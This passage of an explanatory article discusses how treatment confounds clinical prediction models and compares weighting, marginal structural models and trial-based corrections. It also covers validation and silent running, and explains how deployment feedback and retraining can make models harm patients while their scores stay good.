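| Asthma patients | Total | Did not receive intensive care | Deaths among those who did not |
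|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | 500 | 20 | 7 |
| Mild pneumonia | 500 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

If the records do not show severity, the developer sees only that 11 of 100 untreated patients died. Excluding treated patients and adding treatment as a predictor then both give an untreated risk of death of 11%. Both methods rely on the untreated patients being typical of all asthma patients, but most of the untreated patients had mild cases.

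Groenwold and colleagues measured how much such an omission matters in simulated patients whose untreated risks they knew. Two characteristics affected the risk of the outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to receive a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. They built models in several ways, with and without the second characteristic, and used each model to decide whom to treat at a risk threshold of 10%. The table shows the share of patients who needed treatment but whose predicted risk was below the threshold.

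| Method | Both characteristics recorded | One characteristic missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | 25% | 35% |
| Exclude treated patients | 12% | 50% |
| Add treatment as a predictor | 6% | 41% |

With complete records, adding treatment as a predictor was clearly the best method. With one characteristic missing, both corrections missed more patients who needed treatment than ignoring treatment did, but they led to fewer people being treated unnecessarily (12% and 14%, against 17%). Groenwold and colleagues therefore conclude that the choice depends partly on which error matters more. When a model might be used to withhold life-saving care, missing patients who need it is the more serious error.

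A developer who has records of severity can add it to the model as a predictor. But sometimes a doctor will not know the severity at the time of prediction, perhaps because measuring it requires a scan that only a hospital can perform. The developer then needs a way to use severity when fitting the model without making it a predictor.

### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting, which evaluators can also use on test data, does this by letting each untreated patient stand for similar patients who received the treatment. The developer first fits a model of treatment, which estimates each patient's chance of going without it, then gives each untreated patient the weight

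weight = 1/P(A = 0 | X)

A = 0 means the patient did not receive the treatment, and X now includes every recorded factor that influenced the doctors' choice. In the original version of the example, each of the 100 untreated asthma patients counts ten times, which gives 20%.

In the version with severe and mild cases, counting each of the 100 patients ten times would give 110 deaths, or 11%, no better than excluding the treated patients. If the records include severity, the weights differ. A severe case had a 20/500 chance of going without intensive care and counts 25 times. A mild case had an 80/500 chance and counts 6.25 times. The weighted deaths are then

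7 × 25 + 4 × 6.25 = 200

This again gives the correct 20%. The developer can fit the final model to the weighted patients, using asthma as the only predictor, so doctors do not have to enter the severity.

However, the estimate depends heavily on a few people. If eight of the 20 untreated severe cases had died instead of seven, the estimated risk would be 22.5%. Developers should look at the largest weights and report how many patients have them.

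Developers can also keep the treated patients and weight each of them by 1/P(A = 1 | X), but then the final model must include treatment as a predictor. Without it, the weighted data represent a hospital that treats half of every group. In the original example, the predicted risks would be 12.5% with asthma and 6.25% without, which are in the right order but much too low. Groenwold and colleagues tested weighting without treatment as a predictor, and it missed 20% of the patients who needed treatment even when both characteristics were recorded. They note that adding treatment to the weighted model would improve the method.

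### What weighting assumes

Weighting recovers the untreated risk only under three assumptions, which statisticians call exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

Exchangeability means that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk if none of them had received the treatment. This assumption fails for the severe and mild cases when severity is not recorded. A developer cannot test it with the same records, because they lack the information needed to detect the difference. Doctors choose whom to treat partly by how ill patients look, and few databases record that.

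Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of going without the treatment. If doctors had sent all 500 severe cases to intensive care, no untreated patient could have represented them, whatever the weights. The MediQual records completely violate positivity for the admission decision, because they contain only inpatients.

Consistency means that "treatment" and "no treatment" are each defined specifically enough for the recorded outcomes to apply to future patients. Suppose the 100 asthma patients who did not get intensive care stayed on an ordinary ward with oxygen and a doctor nearby. Their death rate measures the risk for asthma patients on a ward, and a developer cannot assume the risk at home is the same.

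### Treatment that starts during follow-up

Weighting is more complicated when people can start treatment at any time over several years, as they can with statins. A person may start a statin because their cholesterol has risen since the prediction, and the statin then lowers it. Using only people who never started a statin would leave a group whose cholesterol had mostly stayed low. Adding later cholesterol readings as predictors would hide the part of the statin's benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol, and those readings don't exist yet at the time of prediction.

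Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, propose a method that weights people by their treatment decisions in each year. A marginal structural model is a model of the outcome under different treatment histories, fitted to people weighted in this way. For year k, with Aₖ for treatment and Xₖ for the characteristics in that year, each person's weight is multiplied by

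P(Aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀)/P(Aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ)

The numerator is the probability of that year's treatment decision given only what was known at the start, and the denominator also takes into account everything recorded since. For example, people with a certain cholesterol level at the start might have a 20% chance of beginning a statin in the third year, while a man in that group whose cholesterol has since risen has a 50% chance. If he does not begin, his weight is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for that year, because he also represents people with rising cholesterol who did begin. If he does begin, it is multiplied by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The final model uses the characteristics at the start and the whole treatment history, and the developer predicts untreated risk by setting every year's treatment to "no".

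Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with one risk factor and two times when treatment could start. In one scenario, half the patients were on treatment at each time, and patients with higher values of the risk factor were more likely to receive it. The researchers then applied each model to new patients who received no treatment and counted how many had a predicted risk above 40%.

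| Model | Patients above the 40% threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Fitted to patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a predictor | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

Only the marginal structural model predicted untreated risk without bias. Because of the bias in the other models, almost half of the patients who qualified for treatment would have missed it with the two that accounted for treatment at the start, and about 90% with the one that ignored treatment. Excluding people already on treatment, as the developers of QRISK3 did with statins, therefore solved only part of the problem in this scenario. But the simulated records contained everything that influenced treatment, so the study does not show how well the marginal structural model performs when some of that information is missing.

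The researchers also applied the method to the English primary care records of 2,974,812 people who had not taken statins. At a ten-year risk threshold of 10%, 26.2% of them would have qualified for statins under the marginal structural model, against 22.6% under a model that ignored later statin use. The weight for high blood pressure rose from 0.14 to 0.26, as one would expect if treatment had been masking part of the risk from high blood pressure.

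Statins probably do not explain the whole gap between 22.6% and 26.2%. Only 5.7% of the people started a statin during the recorded follow-up, and the estimated reduction in the odds of cardiovascular disease from statins was about 10%. Some of the gap may arise because the marginal structural model also corrected for people who left the database, while the comparison model did not. The estimated effect of statins is suspiciously small, since trials have found a reduction in risk of about 25%. Doctors may have prescribed statins to people whose risk was higher than the records suggested, or many people may have stopped taking them.

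### Taking the treatment effect from trials

A developer who trusts the trials more than the records can use the trial result directly, without excluding or weighting anyone. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) built a model that assumes statins cut risk by 25% from the day a person starts them. Under that assumption, people on statins who have three events per 100 people a year would have had four without statins, since 3/0.75 = 4.

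In the invented hospital, the corresponding step is to divide the deaths in intensive care by the relative risk of 0.25. The 45 deaths among treated asthma patients become 180, and adding the 20 deaths among untreated ones gives 200, or 20% of all asthma patients. Unlike weighting, this still works when severity is missing from the records, as long as intensive care has the same relative effect on severe and mild cases.

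| Method | Estimated untreated risk with asthma, severity not recorded |
|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | 5.8% |
| Exclude treated patients, or weight by asthma alone | 11% |
| Divide deaths in intensive care by 0.25 | 20% |

The accuracy of the corrected estimate depends on the assumed treatment effect. If the developer believed that intensive care only halved the risk, the estimate in the original example would be 11% instead of 20%. Trials give fairly precise figures for the effect of statins. But a trial that withheld intensive care from severely ill asthma patients would be hard to justify, so a developer may have no such figure for the pneumonia model.

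Xu and colleagues used the records of 1,678,727 people in England aged 40 to 85, about 14% of whom started statins during the study. Correcting for statins raised the average predicted ten-year risk from 17.3% to 18.5% for men aged 65 and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women of the same age. High cholesterol and diabetes also became somewhat stronger risk factors. But few treatment decisions changed. The proportion of men above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1%, and of women from 33.5% to 34.8%. The correction made the most difference between the ages of 60 and 70, when many people are already above the threshold because of their age.

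Ignoring statin drop-in seems to do limited harm in this population. Xu and colleagues expect a larger effect where more people start statins or risk is higher, for example among people with diabetes. Their correction may be slightly too strong, because it applies the full 25% to everyone with a prescription, including people who stop taking the tablets.

*Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021), a commentary on the study, calls the approach pragmatic and promising. It points out that the approach replaces the assumptions of weighting with the assumption that the effect in the trials holds for the people in the records. The approach also treats the 25% effect as exact, but a developer could instead repeat the analysis with many plausible values and report how much the predictions vary. The commentary recommends using the approach alongside one that estimates the effect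 from the records.

### When the methods disagree

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on 453,451 people in New Zealand, using the PREDICT model of five-year cardiovascular risk. The study estimated the effects of stopping smoking, lowering blood pressure or cholesterol without drugs, and starting drugs for either. One method changed the inputs of the ordinary model, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". Another used inverse probability weighting to estimate each effect from the same records, and a third took the effects from published reviews. The table gives the relative risk of cardiovascular disease with each change.

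| Change | Changing the model's inputs | Weighting | Published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods give roughly similar results for smoking, but conflicting results on whether blood pressure drugs help. The median person with untreated high blood pressure had a five-year risk of 3.9%. Depending on the method, starting the drugs would leave that risk at 3.9%, raise it to 4.5% or lower it to 2.9%. Lin and colleagues consider an increase implausible and say it almost certainly reflects differences between treated and untreated people that the analysis did not capture.

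Such an error also affects estimates of untreated risk. Suppose half of a group takes blood pressure drugs and the group's observed risk is 10%. With the published relative risk of 0.73, the formula gives an untreated risk of 11.6%. With the weighted estimate of 1.16, it gives 9.3%, so the correction lowers the prediction when it should raise it, and the result is less accurate than making no correction.

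The weighted estimates were also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for blood pressure drugs ran from 0.69 to 1.62, which includes the published figure. Weighting could use only the 110,250 people who had a second assessment within two years, and they differed from the rest. For instance, 29% of them had diabetes, compared with 5% of the others. Lin and colleagues used additional weights to correct for these differences.

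The published figures are not a perfect standard either. Some of them measured a slightly different change, such as a fall of 10 mmHg in blood pressure instead of a return to normal. The analysis also took the ordinary model's prediction as the risk without treatment, although some people had started treatment during follow-up. The assumption of consistency is doubtful too, because "lowering blood pressure without drugs" could mean a new diet or more exercise, and the two may have different effects.

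Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar problem in prostate cancer with a different method. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, they aimed to predict whether cancer would spread within five years if nobody had surgery to remove the prostate. They used the g-formula, which models the outcome from treatment and other characteristics and then simulates patients' outcomes without treatment. Of the 710 patients they studied in Turin, 302 had surgery within six months of diagnosis.

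A model refitted to the simulated patients had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.83 for the original model, and it moved 11.6% of the patients into a different risk band, usually a higher one. But surgery appeared to cut the rate of death from other causes by 61%. Removing the prostate is unlikely to prevent that many of these deaths, and Zugna and colleagues suspect that surgeons chose patients who were healthier in ways the data did not fully record. As a result, more patients in the simulation without surgery died of other causes before their cancer could spread, which lowered the predicted risk of spread.

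The team had checked the method by simulating the treatment patients received, and the results closely matched the records. This check can detect a badly fitting model but not one that leaves out a reason patients were treated. A developer can learn more by asking whether the estimated treatment effect is believable. If an effective drug appears to do harm, or an operation appears to prevent deaths it could hardly affect, the estimates of untreated risk are not ready for use.

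### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends mainly on what is known about the treatment effect and on which patients went without treatment.

| What the developer has | Repair | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a randomised trial with an untreated group | Fit the model to both groups, with treatment as a predictor | Whether future patients resemble those in the trial |
| A trial estimate of the effect, and the dates when treatment started | Fix the effect at the trial estimate | Whether the effect holds for these patients, and how predictions change across its plausible range |
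| No trial, but good records of why doctors treated, and untreated patients of every kind | Weighting or the g-formula, or a marginal structural model if treatment starts later | The largest weights, and whether the estimated effect is believable |
| Only clinicians' knowledge that a condition is dangerous | Edit the term, and do not let the model label patients with the condition low risk | The treatment effect that the edit implies |
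| No untreated patients and no evidence about the effect | Keep the model out of this treatment decision | Whether doctors might use it for the decision anyway |

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) also recommends trial data as the best basis for predictions under intervention, and observational data adjusted for confounders as an alternative. Groenwold and colleagues advise developers with trial data to keep the treated patients, because dropping them makes the sample smaller and the predictions less certain. A trial that compares two active treatments does not help, because neither group goes untreated.

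A developer who has both a trial estimate and detailed records can use the two methods side by side, as the commentary on statins recommends. The result is more credible if they agree. If they disagree about the effect of a well-studied drug, the trial is usually more reliable, and the developer should look for what the records are missing.

A statin model is fairly easy to correct because trials have estimated the drug's effect. The Pittsburgh team's model was much harder to correct because the MediQual records contained no outpatients and the team had no trial of admission to draw on. The team could have given asthma a positive weight on the physicians' advice, but had no sound way to calculate the size of that weight. It would have been safer to let doctors decide about every asthma patient without a prediction from the model.

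## Testing the model before and after it guides care

A corrected model may still be wrong, because the correction relied on assumptions, and even accurate predictions can lead doctors to worse decisions. A model's value depends on how patients fare when doctors use it, compared with how they would have fared without it, and only a trial measures that directly. Trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to rule out bad models with cheaper tests first.

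| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the untreated group of a trial | Whether predicted untreated risks are right for patients like those in the trial | Whether doctors would make good use of the predictions |
| Weighted validation on ordinary records | The same for a wider range of patients, if the records contain every important reason for treatment | Errors that come from a reason missing from the records |
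| Silent running | Whether the model works on live data, and which decisions it would change | What would happen to patients if those decisions changed |
| Randomised trial of model-guided care | Whether patients do better when their doctors have the model | Whether the benefit would last if care changed |

### Comparing predictions with untreated patients

Some trials randomly assign patients to treatment or no treatment. The developer can therefore calculate the model's calibration and AUC in the untreated group as usual. Suppose the invented hospital had run such a trial of intensive care, with 50 asthma patients in the untreated group. The untreated-risk model predicts 10 deaths among them, and the current-care model predicts about three. If the true risk without intensive care is 20%, even this small group would usually reveal the reversed risk factor.

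Running that trial with severely ill patients would be unethical. For decisions without a suitable trial, *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) presents a way to use ordinary records to test predictions under intervention, including cases where treatment can start at any time. It cites a review that found 13 studies on such predictions, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed.

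Testing the model only on people who never started the treatment, as Sperrin and colleagues did in 2018, can overstate the risk without treatment. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients waiting for a liver transplant die in the first year, before anyone receives one. Surgeons then choose 40 of the 80 survivors at random for a transplant, and 10 of the other 40 die in the second year. Of the 60 patients who never had a transplant, 30 died, which suggests a two-year risk of 50%. This estimate is too high because the group includes all 20 early deaths but only half of the patients who survived the first year.

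Keogh and van Geloven instead follow all 100 patients and stop counting each one at transplant. The 40 who remain had a 50% chance of going without one, so each counts twice. That gives 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 deaths, or the 40% risk patients would have faced without transplants. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate these weights from the test data, because doctors there may choose patients for transplant differently.

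In simulations where the assumptions of weighting held, the method gave the right answers and detected models that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The shortcut made a correct model of untreated risk look badly calibrated. When Keogh and van Geloven broke the assumptions, their method became biased, but it was still less biased than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They also applied it to the records of 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver between 2014 and 2019. They used 70% of the data to build models of the three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list, with and without a transplant, and tested the models on the rest.

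| | Without a transplant | With a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed outcomes divided by predicted | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| Reduction in prediction error compared with giving everyone the average risk | 66.8% | 12.0% |

The c-index is a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen. The models ranked patients well by their risk without a transplant, but little better than chance by their risk with one. Anyone using them to allocate organs would therefore know much more about who is in danger on the waiting list than about who would do well after surgery.

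The good calibration is less reassuring than it looks, because the models and the test used the same registry and similar weights. In the earlier pneumonia example, weighting without a record of severity gave a risk of 11% instead of 20%. A test on more patients from the same hospital, again without severity, would also give about 11% and make the prediction look perfect. An evaluator should look for test data that record reasons for treatment that the training data lacked.

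### Running the model silently

In silent running, the model calculates predictions for current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. This can reveal practical faults, such as a blood test that arrives an hour after the prediction is due. The model's scores still cannot show that a risk factor is reversed, because patients are receiving their usual care.

The list of decisions that the model would have changed is more useful. In the invented hospital, the rule for sending low-risk patients home would pick out the 1,000 asthma patients, 900 of whom went to intensive care. A clinician who read a few of their charts would see the problem before the rule had affected anyone. Silent running also gives the hospital a record it will need later, of how often each group received treatment before the model guided care.

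### Randomised trials of model-guided care

The systematic review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* reports broad agreement that developers should assess the impact of models meant to guide decisions. It places this assessment after external validation and ideally before the model goes into use. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns the model to some hospitals or doctors and not others, as does *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). Randomising individual patients works less well because a doctor who has learned from the model's predictions may apply the lesson to patients in the group without the model.

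Such a trial tests the model as doctors use it, including whether they look at the predictions and what they do next. Unlike weighting, it does not need a record of every reason for a decision. But a trial that reports only the average outcome can miss serious harm to a small group.

Suppose the invented hospital sends its asthma patients home and gives the 900 intensive-care places this frees to other patients. Deaths among asthma patients rise from 65 to 200, while deaths among the others fall from 765 to about 698. The overall death rate rises from 8.3% to about 9.0%. A trial would need around 27,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The difference among asthma patients is much larger, so about 95 of them in each arm would be enough. The researchers should therefore name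 in the trial's plan the groups in which the developers suspect a reversed risk factor, and state when they will stop the trial if those groups do badly.

If a new trial is not feasible, researchers can sometimes use existing trials to estimate what effect a decision rule would have had. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of blood pressure trials that compared treating people according to their overall cardiovascular risk with treating them according to their blood pressure. This method requires trials in which both treated and untreated patients have the characteristics that the rule uses.

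*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, another systematic review, found that published assessments of models already in use consistently described successful implementation, although many of the models had a high risk of bias. Hospitals may be less inclined to write up failures, so these assessments are weak evidence that models in general help patients.

### Harmful models that keep good scores

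Many hospitals keep monitoring a model's AUC after introducing it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC can stay the same or rise while the model is harming patients. Their example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited and treats those who gain nothing.

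With invented numbers, suppose there are 500 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without it, the figures are 60% and 25%. When a model has a single yes-or-no predictor, its AUC is the average of two shares, here the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones:

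AUC before = (300/500 + 300/500)/2 = 0.60

AUC after = (300/425 + 375/575)/2 ≈ 0.68

The new policy causes 75 extra deaths. The model now separates the two groups better because its use has worsened outcomes in the group that already had the worse prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

Their general result applies to a model with one yes-or-no characteristic. Before doctors have the model, they treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off. This changes care for only one of the two groups, so the change in AUC depends on how that group's outcomes change. If a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with the best prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. If everyone used to receive the treatment, the policy also harms the patients who no longer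 get it. This is true whether the model's AUC on the old data was high or low, so good results in external validation do not rule out harm.

Doctors sometimes reserve treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that seems futile. They do not claim the score has caused harm.

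In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated what would happen for many combinations of treatment effect and risk, to see whether the problem needs unusual conditions. They varied the odds ratios for treatment from 0.4 to 2.5 and those for the risk factor from 1.1 to 2.5, and concentrated on treatments that help on average, since regulators seldom approve others. They still found harmful models whose AUC stayed the same or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, even when the treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other. Because the calculations use no patient data, they show that ordinary treatment effects are enough to cause the problem, but not how common it is.

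### Helpful models that look worse

The opposite can also happen. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure never falls, the warning looks like a false alarm. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) had already argued more generally, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, that the better a model and the response to it work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate.

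Another invented hospital has 2,000 patients, half of whom have a certain risk factor. Without treatment, 20% of those with the risk factor and 8% of the others would die. A drug cuts the risk of death by three quarters, but nobody has been using it. The hospital introduces an accurate model and gives the drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. The next table compares this example with the radiotherapy example and with the first invented hospital's rule for sending asthma patients home, assuming the intensive-care places this frees are not reused.

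| Change after the model arrives | AUC before | AUC after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.68 | 500 | 575 |
| The hospital sends asthma patients home | 0.51 | 0.44 | 830 | 965 |
| Doctors give a drug to patients with the risk factor | 0.62 | 0.44 | 280 | 130 |

After the change, the asthma model and the drug model have the same AUC, which is worse than random guessing, but the asthma model has led to 135 deaths while the drug model has prevented 150. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would be right to withdraw the asthma model but badly wrong to withdraw the drug model.

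Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out how to interpret a change in AUC if their assumptions hold.

| Patients who receive treatment under the model | Earlier policy | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best prognosis | Treat everyone | harm | benefit |
| Those with the best prognosis | Treat nobody | benefit | harm |
| Those with the worst prognosis | Treat everyone | benefit | harm |
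| Those with the worst prognosis | Treat nobody | harm | benefit |

They recommend the table only for checking whether a model used without proper testing may have done harm. It does not cover models with many predictors, or hospitals where doctors already treated some groups more than others. They also suggest that successful prevention may partly explain weak results in live systems, such as those Andrew Wong and colleagues reported for a sepsis model in 2021, but they do not test this.

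Calibration is more informative, but people usually misread it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated to past care stays calibrated in use only if care has not changed, or has changed only for patients the treatment does not affect. This follows from the prediction paradox, since adding or withdrawing an effective treatment moves outcomes away from the predictions. Perfect calibration after deployment therefore suggests that the model has made no useful difference. The rule is less strict for models with many predictors, because benefits and harms can cancel out among patients with the same predicted risk.

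The direction of the error matters most. In the drug example, the model overestimates risk, predicting 200 deaths among patients with the risk factor when 50 die. In the asthma example, it predicts 65 deaths and 200 patients die, so it underestimates risk. A model that gives separate predictions with and without treatment can avoid these errors, since both predictions can remain correct when doctors change whom they treat.

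### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Models go out of date as patients, drugs and record-keeping change, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports growing agreement that developers should update them regularly. If a developer refits a model to recent records, the new version learns from the results of care that the old version prompted.

In the drug example, version 1 correctly predicts a risk of 20% for patients with the risk factor and 8% for the others. The table shows what happens if the hospital refits the model to the latest 2,000 patients after each round and keeps the 10% threshold.

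| Version in use | Predicted risk with the factor | Predicted risk without it | Who receives the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | nobody | 280 |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | patients with the factor | 130 |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | nobody | 280 |
| 3 | 20% | 8% | patients with the factor | 130 |

Version 2 contains a reversed risk factor, although the original data did not. It would still look better in the usual comparison, because its AUC on the records from the first round is 0.56, while version 1's is 0.44. When version 2 is used, the patients it labels safe stop receiving the drug and 150 more people die. A developer who has corrected a model for past treatment can therefore reintroduce the error with one routine update.

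Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They write each new prediction as a function h of the previous one. Higher predictions lead to more treatment and so to lower observed risk, so h slopes downwards and exactly one prediction would reproduce itself. If the slope of h at that point is −1 or below, successive predictions eventually alternate between two values. If doctors respond more gradually, the predictions can settle.

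For instance, suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and doctors respond to a predicted risk of 40% by cutting the patient's risk by 40%, to a prediction of 24% by cutting it by 24%, and so on. Then

h(ρ) = 0.4 × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the predicted risk. Version 1 predicts 40%, and the observed risk falls to 24%. Version 2 predicts 24%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 30.4%. Later versions settle at about 28.6%. The model is then accurate and stable, but the patient is worse off than under version 1. Liley and colleagues show more generally that a stable model need not be the one that prevents the most bad outcomes. They also prove that a better fitting method can produce a worse score in use, which might lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

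The same thing can happen when doctors change a predictor rather than add a treatment. In one example, a score identifies a drug that makes emergency admission more likely, so doctors take patients off it. If the next version of the score links patients' original prescriptions to their later admissions, the drug looks less dangerous than it is.

These results assume a new group of patients in each round, an unchanging illness, and doctors who always respond to a given prediction in the same way. Real updates would be less regular, and in most hospitals a model would not alternate neatly between two values. Even without these assumptions, the bias arises whenever predictions lead to effective treatment and the developer ignores that treatment. Liley and colleagues consider ordinary refitting appropriate if nobody acts on the predictions.

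One solution is to record the treatment that the model prompted and correct for it with the methods in the previous section. Another is to refit the model on a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate a prediction. Liley and colleagues also explored keeping the old version in use and adding a new one that predicts whatever risk remains. That part of their work did not go through peer review, and in some of their simulations the predictions became chaotic.

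A hold-out set can harm the patients in it. If the hospital in the drug example held out a random tenth of its patients, about 100 people with the risk factor would go without the drug in each round, and 15 more of them would die than if they had received it. The developer would see about 20 deaths among these 100 patients, enough to estimate their risk at roughly 12% to 28% and show that the group is not low risk.

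Withholding the model's predictions for some patients is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps than after a trial has shown that it does. A hospital group can also introduce the model in stages and use the sites still waiting as the comparison. In either case, the hospital should withhold only the prediction and leave doctors free to treat as they see fit. The resulting data show patients' risk under care without the model, not their risk without treatment, so a hold-out set of ordinary inpatients in Pittsburgh would have contained the asthma error from the start.

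### What to record while the model is in use

To tell a helpful model from a harmful one, a hospital needs to know more than the predictions and outcomes. For each patient, it should record:

- the model version, the values it used, the prediction and the time
- whether a doctor saw the prediction, and what the doctor decided
- which relevant treatments the patient received, when they started, and why, if the doctor went against the model
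- the outcome, including deaths after discharge
- whether the patient belonged to a hold-out set or a site without the model.

The hospital should then compare treatment and outcomes before and after it introduces the model, separately for groups with conditions that normally prompt treatment. Problems will show up first in treatment rates. Suppose the share of asthma patients who go to intensive care drops from 90% to 50%. Among the first 20 asthma patients, the hospital would expect 18 admissions but see about 10. Expected deaths among those 20 would rise only from 1.3 to 2.5, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

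For a model of risk under current care, the two kinds of information can be read together.

| Deaths in a group | Treatment of the group | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than predicted | Increased | The model may be preventing deaths | Do not lower the predictions to match |
| More than predicted | Decreased | The model may be causing harm | Stop using it for this group and investigate |
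| More or fewer than predicted | Unchanged | Patients or other care may have changed | Consider an update |

A before-and-after comparison is a starting point for an investigation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that it can mix the effect of a model with the effects of other policy changes or a general trend. If deaths were already falling everywhere, a harmful model might appear harmless. Data from sites that do not yet have the model help, because a general trend would affect those sites too.

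### Reporting standards and regulators

Current standards give reviewers limited help with these problems. TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, has a 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI, that covers machine learning. PROBAST is a tool for judging whether a study of a model is likely to be biased. Van Geloven and colleagues propose that both should prompt developers to state the risk estimand, including how the model handles treatment already in use at the time of prediction and treatment that starts later.

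Regulators have paid more attention to what happens after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guiding principles on good machine-learning practice and on plans for changing a model after approval. Under such a plan, a developer can describe certain updates in advance and avoid seeking a new approval for each one. The European Medicines Agency has also recommended planned monitoring in a paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. In 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues judged that the monitoring in all these documents focused on predictive performance and so would not catch a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

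Liley and colleagues had criticised an earlier FDA proposal, from 2019, that allowed updates as long as the developer monitored performance. They called it potentially seriously flawed because of the effects of retraining a model on data it has influenced. At the time, European countries treated an updated score as a new product that needed its own evaluation. That is safer if the evaluation uses a hold-out set, but repeating it for every update costs money and raises the same ethical question about the patients in that set.

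A developer's update plan could go further than these documents require by stating which treatments the model is likely to prompt, how the next version will account for them, and which patients' care the model will not have influenced. The plan could also require the developer to check every new version against the clinicians' written expectations, and to stop the release if a risk factor has switched between raising and lowering predicted risk since the previous version.
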